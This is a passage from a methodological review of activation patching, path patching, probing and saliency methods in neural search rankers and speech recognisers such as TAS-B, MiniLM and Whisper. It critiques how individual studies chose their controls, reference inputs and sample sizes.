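| van Marken and Petcu, word added at the start | None of these; 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 lowered it |
| Savolainen and colleagues, Spanish and Chinese | None |

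Savolainen and colleagues used the original team's dataset, so their data may contain the same misplaced filler. The Spanish and Chinese results are less informative because TAS-B was trained on English text. The test with the word at the start is harder to dismiss because it makes the same change to the same kind of document. In *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise trying a range of corrupted inputs because each can give different information. Here, moving the word was enough to reverse the effect of three heads.

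Savolainen and colleagues also looked for information about document length in the model's activations. They doubled the length of each document by adding repetitions of "guantanamo" and filled the same positions in the baseline with padding tokens, which the model is supposed to ignore. Only patching the class token seemed to have an effect. If the padding positions stayed masked in the patched run, activations copied into them could not have affected any other position, so the experiment's design may explain why patching them had no effect.

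### Small and reversed score differences

TAS-B doesn't always follow the axiom. Van Marken and Petcu found that adding the query word lowered the score in about 8% of pairs. When the document already ended in ten added copies of the word, one more copy lowered the score in 39% of pairs. When the added word lowers the score, the denominator of the recovery formula is negative, so a patch that raises the score gets a negative recovery.

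A denominator near zero causes a different problem. Chen and colleagues made a second set of pairs by replacing every occurrence of a query word with filler, and patching found no important heads. They thought the heads might only amplify relevance that is already there. But van Marken and Petcu found that only 1,029 documents, about 10%, contained any replacement, so the two documents in most pairs were identical. This is a simpler explanation for why patching found no important heads.

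Polyakov, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Towards Best Practices of Axiomatic Activation Patching in Information Retrieval*, introduced a measure that gives less weight to such pairs:

effect = (patched − baseline) / √(1 + (perturbed − baseline)²)

Suppose the two documents' scores differ by 0.1 and a patch raises the score by 0.3. The old measure gives 3, while the new one gives about 0.30. However, the new measure no longer always gives 1 when a patch restores the whole difference. It gives 0.89 if the difference is 2 and 0.45 if the difference is 0.5, which makes it hard to compare results from models whose scores have different ranges.

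### Swapping words instead of padding

More recent work avoids filler tokens where possible. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studies why rankers score documents differently when their wording is male, female or neutral. "Moms" takes two tokens and "parents" takes one, so the researchers replaced "moms" with "mothers", which also takes one. They used a filler token only when they found no suitable replacement, as with "maternity" and "paternity".

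Among these closer pairs, removing the heads that carried the gender signal did not reduce the largest score differences between neutral and gendered documents. In many of the pairs with the largest differences, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" did in "when is a partner too tall?", so replacing it removed a match with the query as well as changing the gender. When the researchers excluded such documents, removing the heads had a more uniform effect.

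In a later study of TAS-B and four other bi-encoders, the strongest effects came from late layers, unlike in the 2024 study. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the later study examined a different property and measured each head's direct effect on the final vectors.

### MechIR

TransformerLens, which Chen and colleagues had modified for their experiments, was made for decoder-only language models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to rankers. The package converts common bi-encoders and cross-encoders into a form that exposes their internal activations. It takes a query and document as input and measures how a patch changes a similarity score or a cross-encoder's output. It also loads standard search collections and builds and pads the pairs used for patching.

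In a demonstration on 1,000 examples, Parry and colleagues added query words to documents and patched the heads of one cross-encoder and one bi-encoder. Several heads in the cross-encoder responded consistently, while no single head in the bi-encoder responded strongly. They consider this fairly intuitive, because a bi-encoder never compares the words of the query and the document directly. But the 2024 study had found four strong heads in TAS-B, which is also a bi-encoder. The demonstration used a less selective sample of queries, which might account for some of the difference.

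### BM25 inside a cross-encoder

BM25 is a ranking formula that counts words and uses no neural network. For a query with words q₁, q₂ and so on, its usual form is

score = Σ IDF(qᵢ) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b · L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, L is the document's length and L̄ is the average length. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words that appear in fewer documents. The setting k controls how quickly repetition stops helping, and b controls the penalty for length. With k = 0.5, b = 0.9 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two by 1.2 and three by about 1.29. In a document twice as long, one occurrence multiplies it by only 0.77.

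Lu and colleagues looked for these parts in a 12-layer MiniLM cross-encoder, and published a later version of the study as *Pathway to Relevance*. They made pairs for most parts of the formula. For example, they added "Quebec" to a document about Quebec to test word counts, and "Toronto" to test whether the model also counts related words. To test length, they added sentences on unrelated subjects. The baseline documents in their examples contain no filler, and the first version does not explain how they aligned the lengths of the two documents in a pair.

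Ordinary patching measures everything that follows from a replacement, including its effects on all later components. The researchers used path patching to isolate the direct connection between two components, a sender and a receiver:

1. Run the baseline document and store its activations.
2. Run the perturbed document and store its activations.
3. Run the baseline again with the sender's activation from step 2. Keep all other components as they were in step 1, except the receiver, and store the receiver's new activation.
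4. Run the baseline once more with the receiver's new activation and measure the change in score.

Suppose ordinary patching of a head raises the score by 0.8, but path patching from that head straight to the output raises it by only 0.1. Most of the head's influence must then pass through later components, which the researcher can test as receivers.

The method changes one contribution to the residual stream and keeps the others fixed, so it relies on the stream being additive. BERT models, like Leela, normalise the whole sum after each addition, so the contributions aren't fully separate. Lu and colleagues did not test whether this affected their results.

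Working backwards from the score, they found three groups of heads:

- *Matching heads*: Thirteen heads in layers 0 to 8 link query words to the same or similar words in the document. The correlation between their attention and word similarity averaged 0.50, compared with 0.13 for other heads.
- *Query heads*: Two heads in layers 8 and 9 spread information about the rarer query words to the rest of the query.
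- *Scoring heads*: Four heads in layer 10 bring the information to the class token. Patching each of them raised the score by more than 30%.

The patching results for added query words and added related words were almost identical across heads, with a correlation of 0.9996. The researchers therefore call the mechanism a semantic version of BM25.

They also found a direction in the model's word vectors that correlated with IDF at −0.71. When they edited one word's value along this direction to make the word count as rarer, documents containing it mostly scored higher, and the opposite edit mostly lowered their scores. This goes beyond what Choi and colleagues could show with probes, although the test documents consisted of a single word repeated several times.

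The evidence on document length is weaker. Adding irrelevant sentences increased the attention of the matching heads but lowered the score. The researchers infer that the model separates the effects of length and matching at a later stage, but they did not find where.

### How well the formula fits

Lu and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the cross-encoder's scores to test whether the parts combine as in BM25. For each query word, the regression's inputs were the word's value along the IDF direction, its total attention to the document in the 13 matching heads, and the product of the two. They tested the regression on 12 search datasets and compared it with ordinary BM25 and a regression on random inputs.

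| Model | Median correlation with the cross-encoder's scores | Mean NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | – | 0.510 |
| Regression on the components | 0.840 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.457 | 0.527 |
| Regression on random inputs | 0.001 | 0.350 |

NDCG@10 measures how well a ranking places relevant documents near the top of the first ten results, with 1 being a perfect score. The regression reached about 88% of the cross-encoder's score. But random inputs reached 69%, because the models only had to reorder ten documents that BM25 had already chosen. On a scale where random inputs score 0 and the cross-encoder scores 1, the regression scores about 0.63.

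The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence, though it still leaves about 29% of the variation unexplained. The comparison with BM25 favors the regression, because the regression learned its weights from the cross-encoder's own scores. The random inputs show that the regression isn't just overfitting, but not that these 13 heads are special, which a regression on the attention of 13 other heads would have tested. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas based on matching words might fit as well. The patching experiments are good evidence that the model uses these heads, but the evidence that it combines their information as BM25 does is mainly a correlation.

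Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) tested part of this account on other models in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, which compared MiniLM with two sizes of MonoBERT, another cross-encoder. They confirmed that all three models contain important matching heads, and that relevance information gathers at the query words before it reaches the class token. But MiniLM seemed to rely on signs that a document is *not* relevant, while the MonoBERT models relied on signs that it is. The account of BM25 in MiniLM may therefore not apply to other cross-encoders. They mostly used gradients and ablation because they thought patching would take too much computation for three models and several datasets.

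### Relevance judgements by large language models

A large language model can also judge relevance when asked whether a document answers a query. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, applied patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model answers "yes" or "no", so they could go back to measuring the difference between two logits.

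The researchers argued that changing a few words is rarely enough to make a relevant document irrelevant. So they replaced the whole document with an irrelevant one and cut the longer document to the length of the shorter. This makes the prompts the same length, but the documents may differ in subject, style and vocabulary as well as relevance. Positions in one document also don't correspond to positions in the other. They therefore patched all document positions at once, and did the same for the query and the instruction.

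Patching had its largest effects at the document tokens in early layers, the instruction tokens in middle layers, and the last token in later layers. When the prompt contained two documents to compare, patching the first multilayer perceptron at all document positions gave a recovery score of 0.64. This score is not very surprising, because only the documents differ between the runs, and the patch brings in much of the other run's text at once.

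Liu and colleagues then removed the heads with the largest effects by replacing their outputs with averages. The results below are for prompts with one document.

| Heads removed | Relevance judgement (F1) | Reordering search results (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the document | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
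| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The comparison with random heads is a stronger control than the 2024 study had. Removing the 20 heads chosen at the document tokens did little more damage than removing 80 random ones, perhaps because other components hold the same information. The heads at the last token mattered most, but at least one of them seems to control whether the model writes "yes" or "no", so removing them may stop the model from giving its answer without affecting its judgement of the document.

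The pattern across layers was similar in two other language models and on a second dataset. The researchers see this as evidence of a universal mechanism, but they patched all document positions together, and quite different mechanisms could look alike at that coarse level.

### Origins, critics and controls

The search studies cite the history of patching more consistently than the speech studies cite the history of probing.

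| Study | Cites Vig or Geiger | Advice on patching it cites | Relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Both | None | Removed the four heads, but compared no fillers |
| Parry and colleagues | Both | None | None in the demonstration |
| Savolainen and colleagues | Neither | Zhang and Nanda | Compared fillers and padding |
| Lu and colleagues | Both | Zhang and Nanda, Heimersheim and Nanda | Random inputs for the regression |
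| Liu and colleagues | Both | Zhang and Nanda, Heimersheim and Nanda | Removed random heads |
| Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff | Vig | Polyakov and colleagues | Matched token counts where possible |

All six papers use changed text instead of noise, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, though two of them cite no such advice. None compares its results under two output measures, which was the other part of the control. Lu and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda for the statement that patching is "a solid foundation for initial analyses", not for a problem with the method. Liu and colleagues cite a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda when they explain that their results might not apply to other prompts. They also report that asking for "document A" or "document B" instead of "yes" or "no" changed the results in the later layers.

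## Attention analysis and causal patching in speech recognition

Search rankers take text as input, but speech recognisers turn sound into text. Methods from language research suit the part that produces text much better than the part that processes sound.

### The encoder and the decoder

OpenAI's Whisper consists of a transformer encoder and a transformer decoder. The encoder pads a recording with silence to 30 seconds and computes 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. The decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. At each layer, it attends to the tokens it has already written, then uses cross-attention to take information from the encoder's final vectors.

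The decoder works like a language model, with a written token at every position and a vocabulary at the output. Each encoder position is a slice of audio with no token to label it, and two recordings of the same sentence line up only if the words occur at the same times. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) also point out in *DecoderLens* that no residual stream connects the encoder to the decoder, so the ordinary logit lens works only on the decoder.

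Some recognisers have no decoder. XLSR-53, a relative of wav2vec 2.0, predicts the text directly from its encoder's vectors.

### French words that sound alike

In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) adapted measures used on text transformers to speech. These measures describe how a model mixes information between positions. To check the measures, they needed sentences in which they knew beforehand which word a recogniser has to rely on.

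In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so the sound of the word can't settle whether to write the final s. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), the cue for spelling the target, "livres", is "les", which sounds different from the singular "le". A model that spells the target correctly should have used the cue, and a good measure should show that.

The researchers found 1,000 such recordings that all five models transcribed correctly. In 720 of them a noun depends on the word before it, such as "les", and in most of the others a verb depends on a pronoun. The right answer is less certain for some of the verbs because "il" (he) and "ils" (they) sound alike before a consonant. The cue can then be as ambiguous in sound as the target, and the published selection rules don't exclude these cases.

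They compared three measures of how much the cue contributes to the target in one layer:

- *Attention* is the average attention weight that the target's positions give to the cue's positions.
- *Attention norm* also takes into account the length of the vector that each weight multiplies. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.6.
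- *Value Zeroing* sets the cue's value vectors to zero, recomputes the layer and measures how much the target's vectors change.

A word in these recordings covered 19 encoder frames on average, so the researchers used forced alignment to find each word's frames and averaged the scores over them. They then divided each word's score by the sentence total to get the cue's share.

In XLSR-53, the cue's share was highest in the middle layers, especially 10, 12 and 15 of 24. In a copy with random weights it was low and about the same in every layer, so the pattern came from training. Attention norm and Value Zeroing gave largely similar results. The raw attention weights were nearly uniform, so the researchers learned little from them.

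The results were different for the medium version of Whisper. In its encoder, the cue's share was hardly higher than the random copy's, except for a slight rise in some late layers. In the decoder, the target depended strongly on the cue's written form, the word "les" in the transcript so far, rather than its sound.

To test this, the researchers removed the cue and measured how far the model's confidence in the target fell. Silencing the cue in the recording lowered XLSR's confidence considerably and Whisper's very little. Whisper's confidence dropped sharply when they replaced the written cue with an unknown token, even though the recording was intact.

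They also trained probes to tell singular targets from plural ones. Accuracy in XLSR-53 rose sharply at around layer 10, where the cue's share was high. In Whisper's decoder it was close to 100%, but it was also very high with random weights, probably because the probe could identify the written word. The probe's score therefore didn't reflect what the decoder had learned, which was clear only from the comparison with an untrained copy. Two of the researchers, Chrupała and Alishahi, had recommended this control for phoneme probes in 2020.

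The homophone test doesn't show that Whisper's encoder ignores context, because the decoder had an easier source of context in the written cue. Probes on the encoder also did better at deeper layers, and the gap between encoder and decoder was smaller in larger versions of Whisper.

### Cross-attention as an explanation

Developers often use cross-attention to estimate when a speaker said each word, which assumes that the attention weights show which sound led to which token. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025), Papi, Fucci and colleagues write that nobody had verified this assumption. They trained speech recognisers and compared the models' cross-attention with saliency maps, which they made by repeatedly blanking out random parts of the spectrogram and recording how each predicted token changed.

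For an English recogniser with six decoder layers, the correlation rose from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.59 in the last. With all layers averaged, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 across models, languages and tasks. Cross-attention operates on the encoder's output, and saliency maps of that output correlated better, at 0.52 to 0.75. Part of the mismatch therefore arises because the encoder has already mixed sound from different moments.

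The "half" in the title comes from reading these correlations as percentages. Squaring them gives the share of variation that cross-attention accounts for, which is about 24% to 40% for the input and 27% to 57% for the encoder's output. That share is less than half in most cases.

Papi and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked moments from the recording and measured how much worse the transcript became. On this test, where higher is better, cross-attention scored 41.2. Saliency maps scored 52.9 when reduced to the same time resolution and 91.3 when they also distinguished frequencies.

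### How repeatable saliency maps are

Saliency maps can serve as a reference only if they are reliable. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such maps stay the same when the network is retrained, in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. They trained wav2vec 2.0 nine times, with different random seeds, to identify a speaker, the speaker's gender or the intent of a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, so they assumed the nine networks rely on similar parts of each recording.

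The measure is overlap, the fraction of the top 20% of positions on one network's map that are also in the top 20% on the other's. If each map marks 20 of 100 frames and they share 12, the overlap is 0.6. Shuffled maps would average about 0.2.

For most combinations of method and input, the typical overlap was below 0.6. The choice of method affected the overlap more than whether the map covered the waveform, the spectrogram or the output of the network's convolutional layers. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between silence and the real recording, was usually the most repeatable. LIME, which hides random parts of the input and fits a simple model to the results, was often barely better than shuffling.

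Combining the saliency scores within each frame or word after computing them did not make the maps repeatable. Hiding one whole word at a time did, but only for the commands in Fluent Speech Commands, the dataset that Choi and colleagues solved perfectly by counting words. The maps were therefore repeatable only on a task that closely resembles text classification.

For speakers and gender, low overlap may not reflect a flaw in the method, because a voice's pitch is present throughout a recording and two equally accurate networks could rely on different moments. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, and that a repeatable map can still be wrong. Their study did not test the method that Papi and colleagues used.

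### Reading the layers as text

Mohebbi and colleagues had built their study around one question with a known answer. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) instead adapted several text methods and applied them to two large models, mostly to find out why the models make mistakes. The models were Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers, and Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder but places its output at the start of a language model's input.

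They first applied the logit lens to the decoders, using 600 recordings in six languages. The probability of the token the model finally chose stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply. But early readings can be confident and wrong, as in Whisper's first layer, where the lens gave its top token a probability of about 1 although the model evidently seldom went on to choose it. They cite the tuned lens but did not compare it with the logit lens, so they did not test the assumption that the output vocabulary fits the intermediate vectors.

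Encoder Lens, a method for studying the encoder, skips the layers after a chosen one and gives that layer's vectors straight to the decoder. The vectors must first go through the encoder's final normalisation step, which rescales them to the range that the decoder normally receives. Without this step, the decoder struggled to produce coherent text.

Langedijk and colleagues had already done essentially the same with smaller versions of Whisper in 2023, and *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) had used and credited their method, DecoderLens. Glazer and colleagues cite neither DecoderLens nor the homophone study. They credit Diffusion Lens, a method for image generators, so a reader following their references would trace the idea to image generation instead of to the earlier work on speech.

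The two studies found different patterns. With Whisper-medium, the decoder could often produce most of the correct transcript from layer 15 of 24. With Whisper-large-v3, layers up to about 22 mostly produced no text or only punctuation. Some layers in the twenties produced fluent but wrong sentences, such as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" for a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose". Around layer 30, the output for about 60% of the samples became repetitive. Only the last two layers produced accurate transcripts.

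Much of this text may come from the decoder, so it may not show the encoder progressing towards understanding the sentence. Langedijk and colleagues gave random noise to the decoder of a small model that solves logic puzzles, and the decoder still wrote answers in the right format. In Qwen2-Audio, decoding from at least one encoder layer produced "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, in three languages. The model probably memorised this sentence from a dataset of emotional speech. An empty or irrelevant output shows only that the decoder can't use a layer's vectors, which may still contain the information.

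### White noise as the reference

To study how recognisers weigh sound against context, Glazer and colleagues generated 700 sentences with a synthetic voice. Each contains an unlikely word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "lice" in "white lice", where a listener would expect "rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 of them.

They then replaced activations in these failed runs, one component at a time, with activations from a recording of white noise, and checked whether the model now wrote the word the voice had spoken.

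| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the wrong word, of 700 | 153 | 251 |
| Corrected by patching either half | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Corrected by patching the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected by patching the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

White noise contains no information about lice, so these corrections must come from disrupting something. The researchers conclude that the encoder contains context-based expectations that can override the sound. This is plausible and need not contradict the homophone study, which used smaller versions of Whisper and found that the gap between encoder and decoder narrows as the model gets larger.

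The percentages are weak evidence for it, though. They appear to count a sentence as corrected if patching any one component worked. Whisper's encoder has 64 components, counting each layer's attention and multilayer perceptron separately. If each patch corrected a sentence 3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would succeed for 86% of sentences. Many of these sentences may also have been close calls between two words, where almost any disturbance could change the result. A useful control would be to apply the same patches to the 547 sentences that Whisper got right and count how many become wrong. The researchers report no such test, nor any other reference recording for this experiment. Noise had already given a misleading picture of BLIP's layers, so they should have tested the assumption that the reference behaves like a normal input.

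Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. Researchers collected 102 recordings that trigger this, then either replaced decoder activations with those from clean recordings without repetition or set them to zero. Changing the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and changing it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Changing self-attention or the multilayer perceptrons had no measurable effect.

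This contrast within the decoder is better evidence than the white-noise result, because the same intervention failed almost everywhere else. The researchers report that one head alone, in layer 18, suppressed repetition by 78.1%. That percentage doesn't match any whole number of the 102 recordings, so it must refer to a subset or a different measure. They don't report whether the transcripts became correct once the repetition stopped.

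### A probe for bad transcripts

Glazer and colleagues also trained a linear probe to distinguish Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst ones, using the decoder's vector at the token that ends the transcript. At layer 22, the probe was 93.4% accurate on LibriSpeech, a set of recorded audiobooks, and 88.1% on Common Voice. The figures for Qwen2-Audio were 70.2% and 83.6%.

The paper describes 150 perfect transcripts and the 200 worst, which make 350 samples, but it reports "creating a 400-sample dataset". Nearly all the accuracies listed for individual layers on LibriSpeech correspond to a test set of 90, which would be 30% of 300. With 90 test examples, the uncertainty around the 93.4% accuracy runs from roughly 86% to 97%, before allowing for the choice of the best layer. The version that Glazer and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 has the same mismatch in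 sample sizes.

Other probes have similar problems. The paper reports 97.0% accuracy in recognising four accents at encoder layer 22, but its appendix lists 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25, so layer 22 would be a very odd exception. A probe that distinguishes pairs of categories, such as countries and clothing, averaged 85.6% accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence that the encoder represents meaning. But many country names share endings such as "-ia" and "-land", so the probe could rely partly on sound. The main text reports 66 pairs and the appendix 47, but the 11 categories listed would make 55 pairs.

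None of these probes has an untrained network as a baseline. The researchers report scores from the encoder's first layer for some properties, such as 55.5% for the speaker's gender, compared with 94.6% at layer 25. As with the early phoneme probes, comparing layers can't show that training made the difference. The missing baseline matters more for the transcript probe, because Mohebbi and colleagues had found that a probe could do very well on a Whisper decoder with random weights. Glazer and colleagues ruled out one shortcut by making sure that good and bad transcripts were equally long, and they cite Belinkov's review of the shortcomings of probing, but they did not test whether the score reflects learning.

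A practical monitor would also have to judge transcripts with one or two mistakes, which this test leaves out.

### Matched recordings in place of noise

Several studies from 2026 patch models with real inputs instead of noise, but they study audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, rather than transcription. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) comes closest to using matched pairs of sentences. It pairs recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions.

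The models they tested chose the right emotion from four options 47.4% of the time on average, while a probe on the vector at the answer position was right 75.2% of the time. To find out whether the models use this extra information, Peng and Nuchged replaced only part of the vector h at that position with the matching part from the other recording, h′:

new h = h + P(h′ − h)

P selects which part to replace: the part aligned with the scores of the four options, a part outside it from which a probe can recover the emotion, or a random part of the same size. Replacing the second part usually had little effect on the answer. The random replacement is a control that the white-noise experiment lacked. Only the answer positions need to correspond, not the frames.

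*Represented but Ignored* (2026) shows that the effect of patching depends on which layer and positions are patched. Patching the answer position at a late layer shifted the models' judgements of tone of voice in the expected direction, while patching it at the first layer did almost nothing. Patching every position at the late layer also changed the output, but less consistently and sometimes in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that the frames in two recordings don't correspond to each other.

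Other studies avoid the alignment problem by keeping the recording fixed and changing the text. In *From Semantics to Readout* (2026), the question names a different event in each run, and the researchers average over the words that name it. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) matches positions by their role in the prompt because the prompts differ in length. Patching the audio positions never restored the answer that the recording supported. Both runs contain the same audio, so this result is a check on the method and not evidence that those positions are unimportant.

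*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) takes activations from a recording that the model handled correctly and inserts them into a run that failed. The two recordings belong to the same class, so the inserted vector may already contain the right answer. If the insertion corrects the output, this therefore shows that the later layers can use such a vector, but not what went wrong in the original run.

None of these studies repeats the test on the 700 ambiguous sentences, though a matched version would be fairly easy to make. The same synthetic voice could say "white rice" and "white lice" in otherwise identical sentences, and an editor could trim the two words to equal length so that the other frames line up. Patching between the recordings would show which components carry the difference between the two words. Comparing these results with the white noise results would show how much the noise had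 affected the latter.
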